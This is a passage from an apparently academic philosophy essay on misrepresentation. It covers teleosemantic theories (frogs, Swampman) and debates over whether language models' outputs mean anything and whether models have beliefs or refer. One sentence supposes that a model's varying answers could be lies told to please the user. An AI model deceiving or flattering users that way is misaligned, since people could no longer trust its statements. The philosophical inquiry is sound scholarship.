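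Millikan then asks what uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the prey-catching system, which shoots out the tongue when the detector fires. Frogs have this system today because it fed their ancestors, and it fed them only when there was food where the tongue landed. So the firing means that there is frog food there. The frog's 20 strikes at lead pellets are errors, because the tongue can't do its job with lead.

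The consumer can also be another animal, as when one beaver splashes its tail and other beavers dive for cover. *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls this way, so the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines what must be the case for the call to be true.

Millikan's theory doesn't require the state to have been reliable. Even if most splashes were false alarms, a splash could still mean danger, as long as diving in response sometimes saved the beavers. Likewise, if the experimenter rolled 95 pellets and let in only five flies, the firing would still mean food, and the frog would make 95 errors. This seems an advantage over any theory on which a state's content depends on how often it occurs with each cause.

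Functions can also cover things that no ancestor met. Millikan suggests that people may inherit a mechanism for learning to recognise individual faces, and that once someone learns Paul's face, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of recognising him. Anna's mechanism fails at that function when it responds to the stranger.

But Millikan's theory can give a state a surprising content. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces an inner state in response to red. They enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the trait spreads only because of that protection. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means something like "no snorf here". But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd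 of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state has this content and replies that we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise no animal's senses could represent food as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

Karen Neander returns to explaining content by causes. In the formula that Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* takes from her 2017 book, a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. On this view, the kimu's state means "red", because the mechanism was set off by red and never by the absence of snorf. The frog's detector can't respond to nutrition as such, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Its firing means roughly "something small, dark and moving", so the frog makes no errors with the pellets.

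A frog can still make other kinds of error. If its thalamus, a part of the brain, is damaged, it will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. To avoid the conclusion that the frog's state represents light on the retina, Neander adds that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

### Shea on learning and persistence

Shea holds that a system can acquire functions through natural selection, learning with feedback, or persistence, where an activity helps the individual that performs it to survive. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil more suitable for them. On his account, a system has representations when it performs a task by processing internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlation.

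He starts with how representations explain success and failure. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in patterns that correlate with the rat's location. If they misrepresent its position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and doesn't reach its food. The cells' activity alone would explain how the rat's legs moved, but to explain why it missed the food, we also need to know what that activity represented.

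Shea's use of feedback avoids part of Fodor's objection about the fox. Suppose a pigeon at first pecks at both a green light and a blue one, but gets grain only for pecking at the green one. Its pecks at the blue light can be errors even during training, because they did nothing to establish the habit. Nobody has to say when learning ended, and the explanation depends on which pecks produced grain, not on what the trainer intended. It is still unclear whether the pigeon's state means "green light" or "grain here".

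Shea limits his account to relatively simple states and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, so an error in a rat's hippocampus may be a different thing from Anna's false belief. The difference is greater for the man who thinks that five and seven make eleven, because numbers don't cause detectors to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the most serious objection to teleosemantics is that it struggles to explain our more sophisticated concepts, but adds that no rival naturalistic theory explains them clearly either.

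### Whether the frog was wrong about the pellets

Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine a state's content precisely enough. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, a frog does equally well whether its state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Teleosemanticists usually reply that when two effects always occur together, it can still be true that only one of them caused a trait to spread. For example, a heart always thumps when it pumps, but hearts spread only because they pump.

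This answer doesn't settle the frog's case, because its prey's appearance and food value both contributed. The appearance set off the detector, and the food value kept the frog alive. Neander makes the point with a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can reach higher pasture, eat better and have more young. Each of these effects helped the gene spread, and nothing in the example makes one of them the gene's sole function.

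The competing contents give different numbers of errors. In the table, the second column of results supposes that the experimenter had used pellets of nourishing food in place of lead. (Nicholas Agar proposed the content in the last row, which combines the features that mattered to selection.)

| Content of the firing | Follows from | Errors in 100, lead pellets | Errors in 100, food pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
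| fly or pellet | Dretske's condition on information | 0 | 0 |
| small, dark, moving thing | Neander, and apparently Fodor | 0 | 0 |
| fly | the ordinary description | 20 | 20 |
| frog food | Millikan | 20 | 0 |
| small, dark, moving food | Agar | 20 | 0 |

*How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes choosing between contents by how well they fit scientific work on frogs, rather than by intuition. This may support Neander's view, since mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain represents visible surfaces before it represents anything hidden. Even if the detector represents a small, dark, moving thing, a later state, closer to the decision to strike, may represent frog food.

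Daniel Dennett and David Papineau think a frog's states may have no more definite content than this. If so, there is no fact about whether the frog made 20 errors or none. That seems acceptable for frogs, but for people it would often leave no fact about whether they were mistaken. Frances Egan argues that Shea, too, gets definite contents only by relying on pragmatic considerations, and that cognitive science doesn't strictly need content to explain anything. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing.

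### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a physical duplicate of him. Suppose it produces a duplicate of Anna instead. She walks into the station, sees the stranger, calls out "Paul!" and waves. Everything inside her is as it is in Anna, but she has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On these theories, her states therefore have no functions and no content, so she can't be right or wrong about anything, including who the man is. Most people find this hard to accept.

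Externalism about reference explains some of this without appealing to functions. The duplicate has never met Paul or heard of him, so no causal chain connects her use of "Paul" to him. But she still seems able to see a man and wrongly think he is wearing a hat.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with a story about his car, a Tercel. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble an exact copy of it, except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody made the gauge to show anything, so it isn't failing at anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Many people will agree about the gauge but not about the duplicate person, because she may be conscious. If she has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to her that something is red, and seeming has content. Dretske denied that she would be conscious, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of content.

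Millikan and Neander question whether the intuition matters. In 1700 people would have called Putnam's XYZ "water", and they would have been wrong, because they didn't know what water was. Similarly, a duplicate could seem to have beliefs without having them. The defence is fair if the theory works well for actual creatures, but the theory's trouble with the frog makes the intuition harder to dismiss.

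Shea's reply is easier to accept. According to Landau and Keren, he grants that a new Swampman has no settled content, but thinks its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. After reaching for a few door handles, the duplicate could then be wrong about where one is. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) examines the worry that teleosemanticists use the evolutionary past to explain what goes on in an individual now. Functions that come from learning may also help with this worry.

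### What a system needs in order to misrepresent

The theories set different conditions for a living or built system to misrepresent something:

- On Dretske's theory of functions, the system must have come to use a state because it indicated a certain thing, and the state must then occur without that thing. His strict definition allows no false alarms in the earlier period.
- On Fodor's, the wrong causes must depend on the right one at the time. History is irrelevant, so a duplicate fresh from the swamp could be in error.
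- On Millikan's, something must use the state, and it must exist today because its predecessors benefited when such states matched the world. The state is false when the match is missing.
- On Neander's, selection must have favoured a mechanism for producing the state in response to some feature, and something else must then set it off. The mechanism's predecessors must have been able to respond to that feature.
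- On Shea's, the system must process the state in performing a task, and selection, learning or persistence can explain why it performs that task. The state is false when the condition that would explain success doesn't hold.

All of these accounts except Fodor's require some past success, which makes it hard for them to allow for an error that everybody has always made. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that colour may be an example, since perhaps nothing has the colours we seem to see and our experience has always been wrong in the same way. She thinks Fodor's theory has difficulty with this too. A defender of these accounts can say that colour experience represents whatever property of surfaces helped our ancestors find fruit, but it seems wrong for a theory of content to rule out such a thorough error in advance.

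A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong in an ordinary sense, because people made it to show how much fuel is left. According to Landau and Keren, Shea's account counts design among the sources of function. But designers' intentions already have content, so a theory of where content first comes from can't begin with them. For a machine to misrepresent independently of what people intend, its states would need to get their functions from some other process, such as learning from its own successes and failures. It is disputed whether training a neural network is such a process.

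## The case that language models have no beliefs to be false

If Gemini 3 was like an out-of-date calendar, only its readers could have been wrong about the year. Several philosophers think every language model is like the calendar in having no beliefs. Some deny that a model's sentences mean anything. Others say the sentences have meaning, but only meaning that comes from people. Another argument is that models are indifferent to whether what they write is true.

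### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a short argument:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models lack those attitudes.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

A string that means nothing can't be false, so on this view Gemini 3's "it is 2024" was neither true nor false.

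The case for premise 1 starts with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat the sentence was about, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

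This matters for all sentences, not only ambiguous ones, because marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and the same marks would mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so something about the speaker has to connect her words to one set of conventions. She needn't consciously think about conventions, since that requirement would exclude children. It is enough that she has a concept corresponding to the word and that this concept explains why she says it.

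Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend premise 2 by pointing to how models work. Tokens often aren't units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever meaning the writer had in mind. Networks of the same kind can process proteins or brain scans. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the trains go, whereas a model has only stored information about which tokens tend to occur together. If it has any beliefs at all, they are about those correlations.

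Premise 2 seems the weaker of the two. The code for "bat" starts out the same in every sentence, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that attention then updates it using the surrounding words, so the activations at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that activations, like marks on paper, are open to endless interpretations. But the same is true of Sita's brain states, considered simply as physical states, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't doubt that she has concepts. The theories of Dretske, Millikan and others are attempts to explain what rules out the wrong interpretations of a brain, and we would have to know whether any of them applies to a model.

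Meaningless outputs wouldn't show that models have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who speaks no French reading French sentences aloud phonetically. We can doubt that the sentences mean anything when he says them without doubting that he has beliefs. So premise 2 matters more here than the conclusion, and the version of the premise that Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend allows one kind of error. A model with beliefs about tokens could be wrong about how often "sofa" follows "the cat sat on the", though not about the year.

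### Borrowed meaning

Perhaps a model can borrow the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text, as externalists about reference have suggested. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing also takes an intention, as it does in Kripke's chain of communication. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark hasn't borrowed its reference. They add that if causal history alone fixed reference, a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer, because he dominated the training text. (This example also treats the name's code as if context never changed it.)

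Another suggestion is that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Someone who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from the separate claims A and B, and infer each claim from "A and B". A model's text may follow the same pattern. But an electrical circuit that turns on a light only when both switches are on follows it too, and nobody thinks the circuit is combining propositions.

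Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. They borrow an example from Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand accidentally leaves a trail that looks like an English sentence. A passer-by will read it, but will agree when pressed that the trail means nothing. On their account, readers of chatbots likewise pretend that a competent speaker produced the words, and so give them an "ersatz meaning". Someone who reads "it is 2024" this way may form a false belief, even though the string itself is meaningless and therefore not false.

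The ant comparison makes the usefulness of chatbots look like luck. An ant's trail almost never forms a sentence, but a model regularly produces sensible ones because people wrote sensible ones in its training text. A more moderate denial that models have beliefs starts from this connection.

### Text that inherits its meaning

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology" like the library or the printing press. Their version, bibliotechnism, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into a faulty copier, because the copied words inherit their meaning from words that a person wrote.

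Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning. Their example is a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from a list. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is meaningful and false, though perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The words in the new sentence get their meaning from earlier uses, and its structure comes from a sentence that a person wrote. A program that drew single words at random might also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they judge that this would be meaningless, like a sentence formed by wind blowing sand.

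On this view, language models are like the name-swapping program. The order of a model's words depends on the text it was trained on, so it is not accidental. A model produces intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a dilemma. If "intelligible" means only that a reader could make sense of the text, the text has only ersatz meaning. If it means that the reader's interpretation matches the producer's, the model has no interpretation to match. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same strings, so the model isn't sensitive to meaning.

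But a photocopier would also produce the same page in either community, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning. In each community, the copy means what the original means. Their better point is that copying has to preserve meaning, and someone who copied out a book carelessly enough would lose its meaning. It is hard to say how much rearrangement would do this.

If the inheritance view is right, a sentence can be false even when nobody is mistaken. "Plato was born in 1564" is about Plato and gives the wrong year, but the program that produced it believes nothing. Gemini 3's "it is 2024" could have been false in the same way. This seems a better account of the incident than saying the words meant nothing, and it doesn't attribute any beliefs to the model.

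### Names that nobody had used before

After defending this view, Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them without revealing their identity. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take Starlight to be Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training text had called Robespierre by that name, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that text.

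A second example involves no historical person. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe the picture. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because the picture didn't exist yet.

These cases matter for error because a false sentence has to be about something. Suppose the model draws a house, names the left-hand window "Wib", and then writes "Wib is to the right of the door." That looks like a false sentence about the window. If the model itself connected "Wib" to the window, it has met the first condition for misrepresenting something, and it did so without inheriting the connection from anybody.

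Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which people might have supplied the connection after all:

- The people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning might have done it. But models without that training could probably manage the task too.
- The designers might have done it, as the makers of a thermometer intend it to report temperatures that nobody has yet thought of. But one team could build a model to chat and another could build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
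- The user might intend the new name to stand for whoever the text best describes. But a random process could happen to generate the same request, with no user behind it.
- Readers might give the name its reference. But if a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, readers of this sort could learn from it, and the frog still wouldn't be speaking English.

The reply about users isn't very convincing, because in the actual case there was a user, and many people won't share the intuition that the name would refer to Robespierre if nobody had asked for it. But the user's intention can't determine who the name refers to if the description contains mistakes. If the person GPT-4 chose never wrote a famous pamphlet, for example, the text might fit somebody else better, as the usual story about Gödel fits Schmidt. Even without mistakes, the description hardly singles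 out Robespierre, since Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with him.

This also weakens the Starlight example, since nothing in the text shows that GPT-4 had settled on anyone. The picture is better evidence because we can see what the names are supposed to stand for.

If models have beliefs and intentions, they can introduce names as people do, and the difficulty disappears. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models do have beliefs and intentions. They also have some sympathy for the compromise view that most of a model's text inherits meaning but its new names mean nothing.

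### Belief and the whole conversational system

In "Talking about Large Language Models" (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against careless talk of belief. When someone asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon, it computes which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan doesn't think this amounts to knowing anything. A chatbot, which adds turn-taking and perhaps other tools, is a better candidate for having beliefs. But he thinks the word "belief" still fits poorly if the chatbot only exchanges text, because believers can check what they think against a world they share with others.

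Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a person has a belief only if she ought to change it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that she ought to change it only if she can. A model's weights don't change during ordinary use, so it might seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does adapt to information in its prompt, even if the effect ends with the conversation. They suggest that its temporary states could be beliefs even if its stored ones are not. Gemini 3 could then have had a false belief about the date during one conversation, until the search tool supplied the evidence.

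Shanahan and colleagues have proposed describing what chatbots do as role play. Goldstein and Levinstein take more seriously another of Shanahan's points, that a small change in a prompt's wording can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as serving any settled goal. They offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the varying answers are lies. The second reply allows the model to have beliefs but makes a false answer poor evidence of a false belief, because a liar may know the truth.

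### Indifference to truth

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to avoid it. They argue that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that looks like human writing, so it produces statements regardless of whether they are true. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system normally perceives things correctly.

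Indifference of this kind rules out sincere assertion but not belief. A car salesman who says a car had one careful owner, without knowing or caring whether it did, isn't telling us what he believes about the owner. But he has plenty of beliefs, including some false ones, and he may even have one about the owner. If a chatbot is like him, its statements are bad evidence of its beliefs, and we have to look elsewhere for them.

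A stronger version of the argument is that perhaps nothing in a language model regards anything as true, because training rewards successful prediction and never truth as such. A model might never care about the truth, even in the way the salesman does when he wants to find his keys. If so, it would have no beliefs behind its statements either.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model predict text, as learning some physics helps it predict a physics textbook. Natural selection doesn't reward truth as such either, yet on Millikan's theory it produced frogs that can be wrong about whether there is food in front of them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to give a model's states functions, even though training adjusts the weights to lower the loss rather than at random.

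That reply works best where people usually write the truth. When most of them repeat a popular mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Its state might then have the function of tracking what people say, and it would still be performing that function when the output was false. The frog's case is different, because a lead pellet doesn't feed it no matter how many other frogs have swallowed one. So indifference to truth is a reason to doubt that a false output always expresses a false belief, but it doesn't show that models can't have false beliefs.

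### Two arguments that models have beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what ChatGPT seems plainly to do. If you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. They treat this as an observation, and reach belief in a few steps:

1. ChatGPT reliably gives correct answers to questions on many topics.
2. Anything that does so knows things about those topics.
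3. Anything that knows things believes them.
4. Therefore ChatGPT has beliefs.

Similar steps lead to intentions, goals and reasoning, and eventually to "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

Cappelen and Dever think many sceptics wrongly infer "it just predicts text" from "it predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also money. They also think that lists of failures don't show that a model lacks beliefs. ChatGPT once explained in detail how a man had crossed the Channel from England to France at low tide, but eight-year-olds also make things up and contradict themselves, and they have beliefs. Arguments from low scores can also go out of date. One early model solved 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles that people solved 78% of the time, and its successor did much better.

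They are right that mistakes don't count against belief in general, since only a believer can have a false belief. But in their first step they describe ChatGPT as understanding and answering, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye regard as part of the pretence. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that such descriptions are neither pretence nor loose talk. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts both that people judge chatbots by human standards and that traditional philosophical theories have built-in human assumptions. If both are true, first impressions and established theories are both unreliable starting points.

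The argument also doesn't establish false belief, because it infers belief from knowledge, and nobody can know something false. By this argument, ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't follow that a wrong answer expresses a false belief. That would require wrong answers to express beliefs as right ones do, and they don't always, since some are slips or lies. Cappelen and Dever mention Donald Davidson's view that error is possible only against a background of widespread success. On that view, a system with many true beliefs would at least be the kind of thing that could have false ones.

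Goldstein and Levinstein instead test models against existing theories. They look for internal states that carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from something like selection. They find strong evidence of such states. Beliefs also have to guide action, and they find the evidence for that inconclusive. Coding agents, which are models that write and run software, can break a task into steps, test the results and revise a plan that fails. But users set the agents' goals, and each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones.

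So a model might misrepresent the world roughly as a frog does, without having a false belief like Anna's. Goldstein and Levinstein add that some of their conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. If so, there might be no sharp line between a false representation and a false belief.

### What is still in dispute

Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Four of these disagreements affect what we should say about Gemini 3's output "it is 2024".

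The parties disagree about whether the words, or anything inside the model, were about the year at all, and whether some internal state represented the year as 2024 or only made "2024" a likely continuation. They also disagree about the model's behaviour. It defended its answer consistently for a while, but it isn't clear how much consistency belief requires, or whether consistent behaviour would be enough without the right internal states.

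Finally, even if they agreed there was an error, they could disagree about whose it was. It can't simply have been copied from the people who wrote the training text, because those who wrote "it is 2024" in 2024 were right. The error appeared only when the sentence was generated in November 2025, and it might belong to the model, to the chatbot with its search tool turned off, to something that existed only for that one conversation, or to nobody except a reader who believed it.

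## Whether a language model's words and states are about things in the world

A model can be wrong about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only if something in the model is about him. Philosophers have offered two kinds of argument that this condition can be met. One appeals to the history of the name to argue that "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano. The other appeals to training to argue that some of a model's internal states have the function of carrying information about the world. The history of the name might be enough for a false sentence about Peano, but a false belief about him seems to need an internal state about him as well.

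### Luke's text message

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares two texts that both read "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". One is a trail that ants made by accident, like the one left by Putnam's ant, and the other is a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem.

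Now suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one sentence. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the only thing of substance he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He is still wrong about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the history of the name, as Kripke does with the student who is wrong about Gödel, and they extend the explanation to models:

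1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a speech community whose use of it goes back to Peano.
2. The name has the same history in a model's training text.
3. So if the model belongs to that speech community, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

This answers the common objection that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string can't determine what it refers to. The point about form is correct, but the strings in the training text come from people who were using them to refer to things, whether or not the model has any access to that history. Luke has no access to the history of his word either, and he thinks the word goes back to the man who proved the theorem.

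Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that models belong to a speech community is that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, though they don't claim to have shown that models belong to one. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, for instance from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are well placed to learn such connections between words. A model's training text also comes from many communities, which could leave it indeterminate what some of its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept this, and add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

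They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most of us would say that Izzy had joined our speech community and was wrong about Peano. The example is convincing evidence that someone so isolated from the world can still join. But Izzy wants to get out, and presumably means his words as the rest of us do, so his case doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could join too.

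### Whether a speaker must intend to use a name as others do

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Kripke never thought a name's history was enough to fix what it refers to. On Kripke's account, each speaker in the chain must also intend to use the name as the previous speaker did.

For Mandelkern and Linzen, such an intention would have to be an implicit one to go along with how others use the word. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because then Luke would be referring to Gödel. Nor can it be an explicit thought about speech communities, since small children refer to things without one. They leave open whether a model could have the implicit intention, and warn against asking more of models than of children.

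Ostertag also argues that history alone couldn't fix reference even for people. The history of the word "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H₂O and not to Putnam's XYZ, because H₂O figures in that history and XYZ doesn't. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever H₂O was and so figures in the history just as much.

Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists doesn't by itself restrict "water" to pure samples of H₂O, because chemists also use the word loosely, as when they ask for a glass of water at lunch. If only their scientific uses count, we have to explain how everyone else defers to exactly those uses. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants a warm water bath has a looser standard for what counts as water than one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes.

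This is a real difficulty for the claim that history alone grounds reference, but it concerns how "water" first came to refer to water. Presumably the interests and abilities of the people who used the word settled that it referred to the liquid and not an ingredient of it. Luke didn't have to settle this again when he learned the word, and perhaps a model doesn't have to either. Ostertag agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had the right intentions, or if passing on a name didn't require deference to other speakers. He doubts that either condition holds.

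Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model can take over a name without having any intentions. He assumes that models have no mental states at all, which makes this harder to show. A model can't name a baby by pointing at it, but it doesn't need to, because it receives names that people have already given. So Koch asks what receiving a name requires, and separates learning the name from using it afterwards.

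People mostly use familiar names automatically, without thinking about following others. So according to Koch, later uses of a name can require only that the speaker doesn't intend to use it in a new way, and a system with no intentions always meets that condition. Learning a name requires more, because something has to ensure that the learner's use will continue the existing one. In people, an intention does this. Koch thinks Kripke introduced the intention to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. In a model, the design of the system ensures continuity instead, because training makes the model apply words as the training text does.

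Koch's account also suggests an answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. He allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from its user, though only for that conversation. "Muhammad" could then refer to the customer, even if the name mostly referred to the boxer Muhammad Ali in the training text.

The step from design to continuity of use is the doubtful one. Training makes a model produce a name where people would have written it. Whether the model is then using the name as they did depends on whether using a name requires a purpose. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues, against Koch, that a model's uses of names aren't links in human chains of communication, but it agrees with him that the model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false. The subtitle mentions "design intention", which suggests that the intentions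 of the model's builders take the place of the chain.

Even if Koch is right, he has shown only what a model's words refer to. He sets aside whether the model itself uses them to refer to anything, as Luke uses his. A sentence the model produces could therefore be false without the model being mistaken, as with Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program. The model would be mistaken only if something inside it played the role that Luke's belief plays in him.

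### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It seems impossible, because every entry leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026) raises it again for language models. A model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes further vectors from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of these vectors are about dogs or rainstorms, independently of how people interpret them, or only about patterns in text.

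Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the sceptical answer with an example from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would give itself away if somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that the castaways never notice. The octopus's "coconut" still seems to mean nothing, because the octopus has never had any contact with coconuts.

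The word "grounding" has at least five senses in this debate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding matters here. Referential grounding connects a representation with a thing in the world, such as the word "dog" with dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects "dog" with stored sights and sounds of dogs, relational grounding connects it with words such as "pet" and "furry", and epistemic grounding connects it with a database of facts about dogs. Communicative grounding is the process by which two people make sure they have understood each other.

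A stored image of a dog can't solve the problem by itself, since we can still ask what makes it an image of dogs. The same goes for the other words and the database entries. People who coordinate what they mean must already mean something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but thinks the problem is unsolved.

In a summary of the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world:

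1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

This is a version of teleosemantics. They think that text can satisfy the first condition because its writers live in the world, and what they write depends on what they find there. Most of us also know about quarks and ancient cities only through books and instruments. They concede, however, that a language model depends entirely on such intermediaries, which makes it substantially different from any animal.

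Their main argument for the second condition appeals to fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots further to be helpful, harmless and accurate, often by having people rate the answers. An answer's accuracy depends on how things are in the world. So if a state survives this training because it helps the model give accurate answers, it survives because of the information it carries about the world. The state may have existed before fine-tuning. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and they now have a function in flight because flight helps explain why birds still have them. Similarly, fine-tuning could keep a state that pre-training produced for a different reason.

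More tentatively, they suggest that training a model to predict text may sometimes be enough, without fine-tuning. Suppose a model is trained only to predict legal moves in a board game from a list of earlier moves. It will do better if some internal state tracks the positions of the pieces, so training may select a state because it tracks them.

They don't claim that a model with such states has a mind or understands anything. They also deny that adding a camera or a robot body is enough to make a model's states about things in the world. A model that receives images might track only patterns among pixels, and a model's states don't become about the world just because its commands move a robot. Some recent robot models are better candidates, because their training connects what the system sees and does with whether it succeeds.

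Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that this approach starts from the wrong kind of theory. Some theories explain how mental states get their content, and others explain how words get theirs. He argues that we should use the theories about words to decide whether a model's words have meaning. He finds it implausible that models are a source of mental content, but he thinks it doesn't follow that their outputs are meaningless, because using a word meaningfully can depend on a language that already exists.

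Grindrod applies two theories of this kind, Evans's and Millikan's. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name and keep supplying the practice with information, from consumers, who rely on the producers. On this theory, a model could use "Peano" meaningfully but couldn't be a producer. This fits well with Evans's view that someone can say something about Feynman without being able to think about him. On Millikan's theory, words have functions of their own, as do states inside an animal.

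This seems the right way to treat the words, and it avoids the need to find intentions in a model. But it only lets us say that a sentence about Peano is false, and leaves open whether anything in the model is wrong about him. Grindrod's starting point is better for his question, but a question about false belief eventually requires looking at internal states.

### The prediction of text and the tracking of facts

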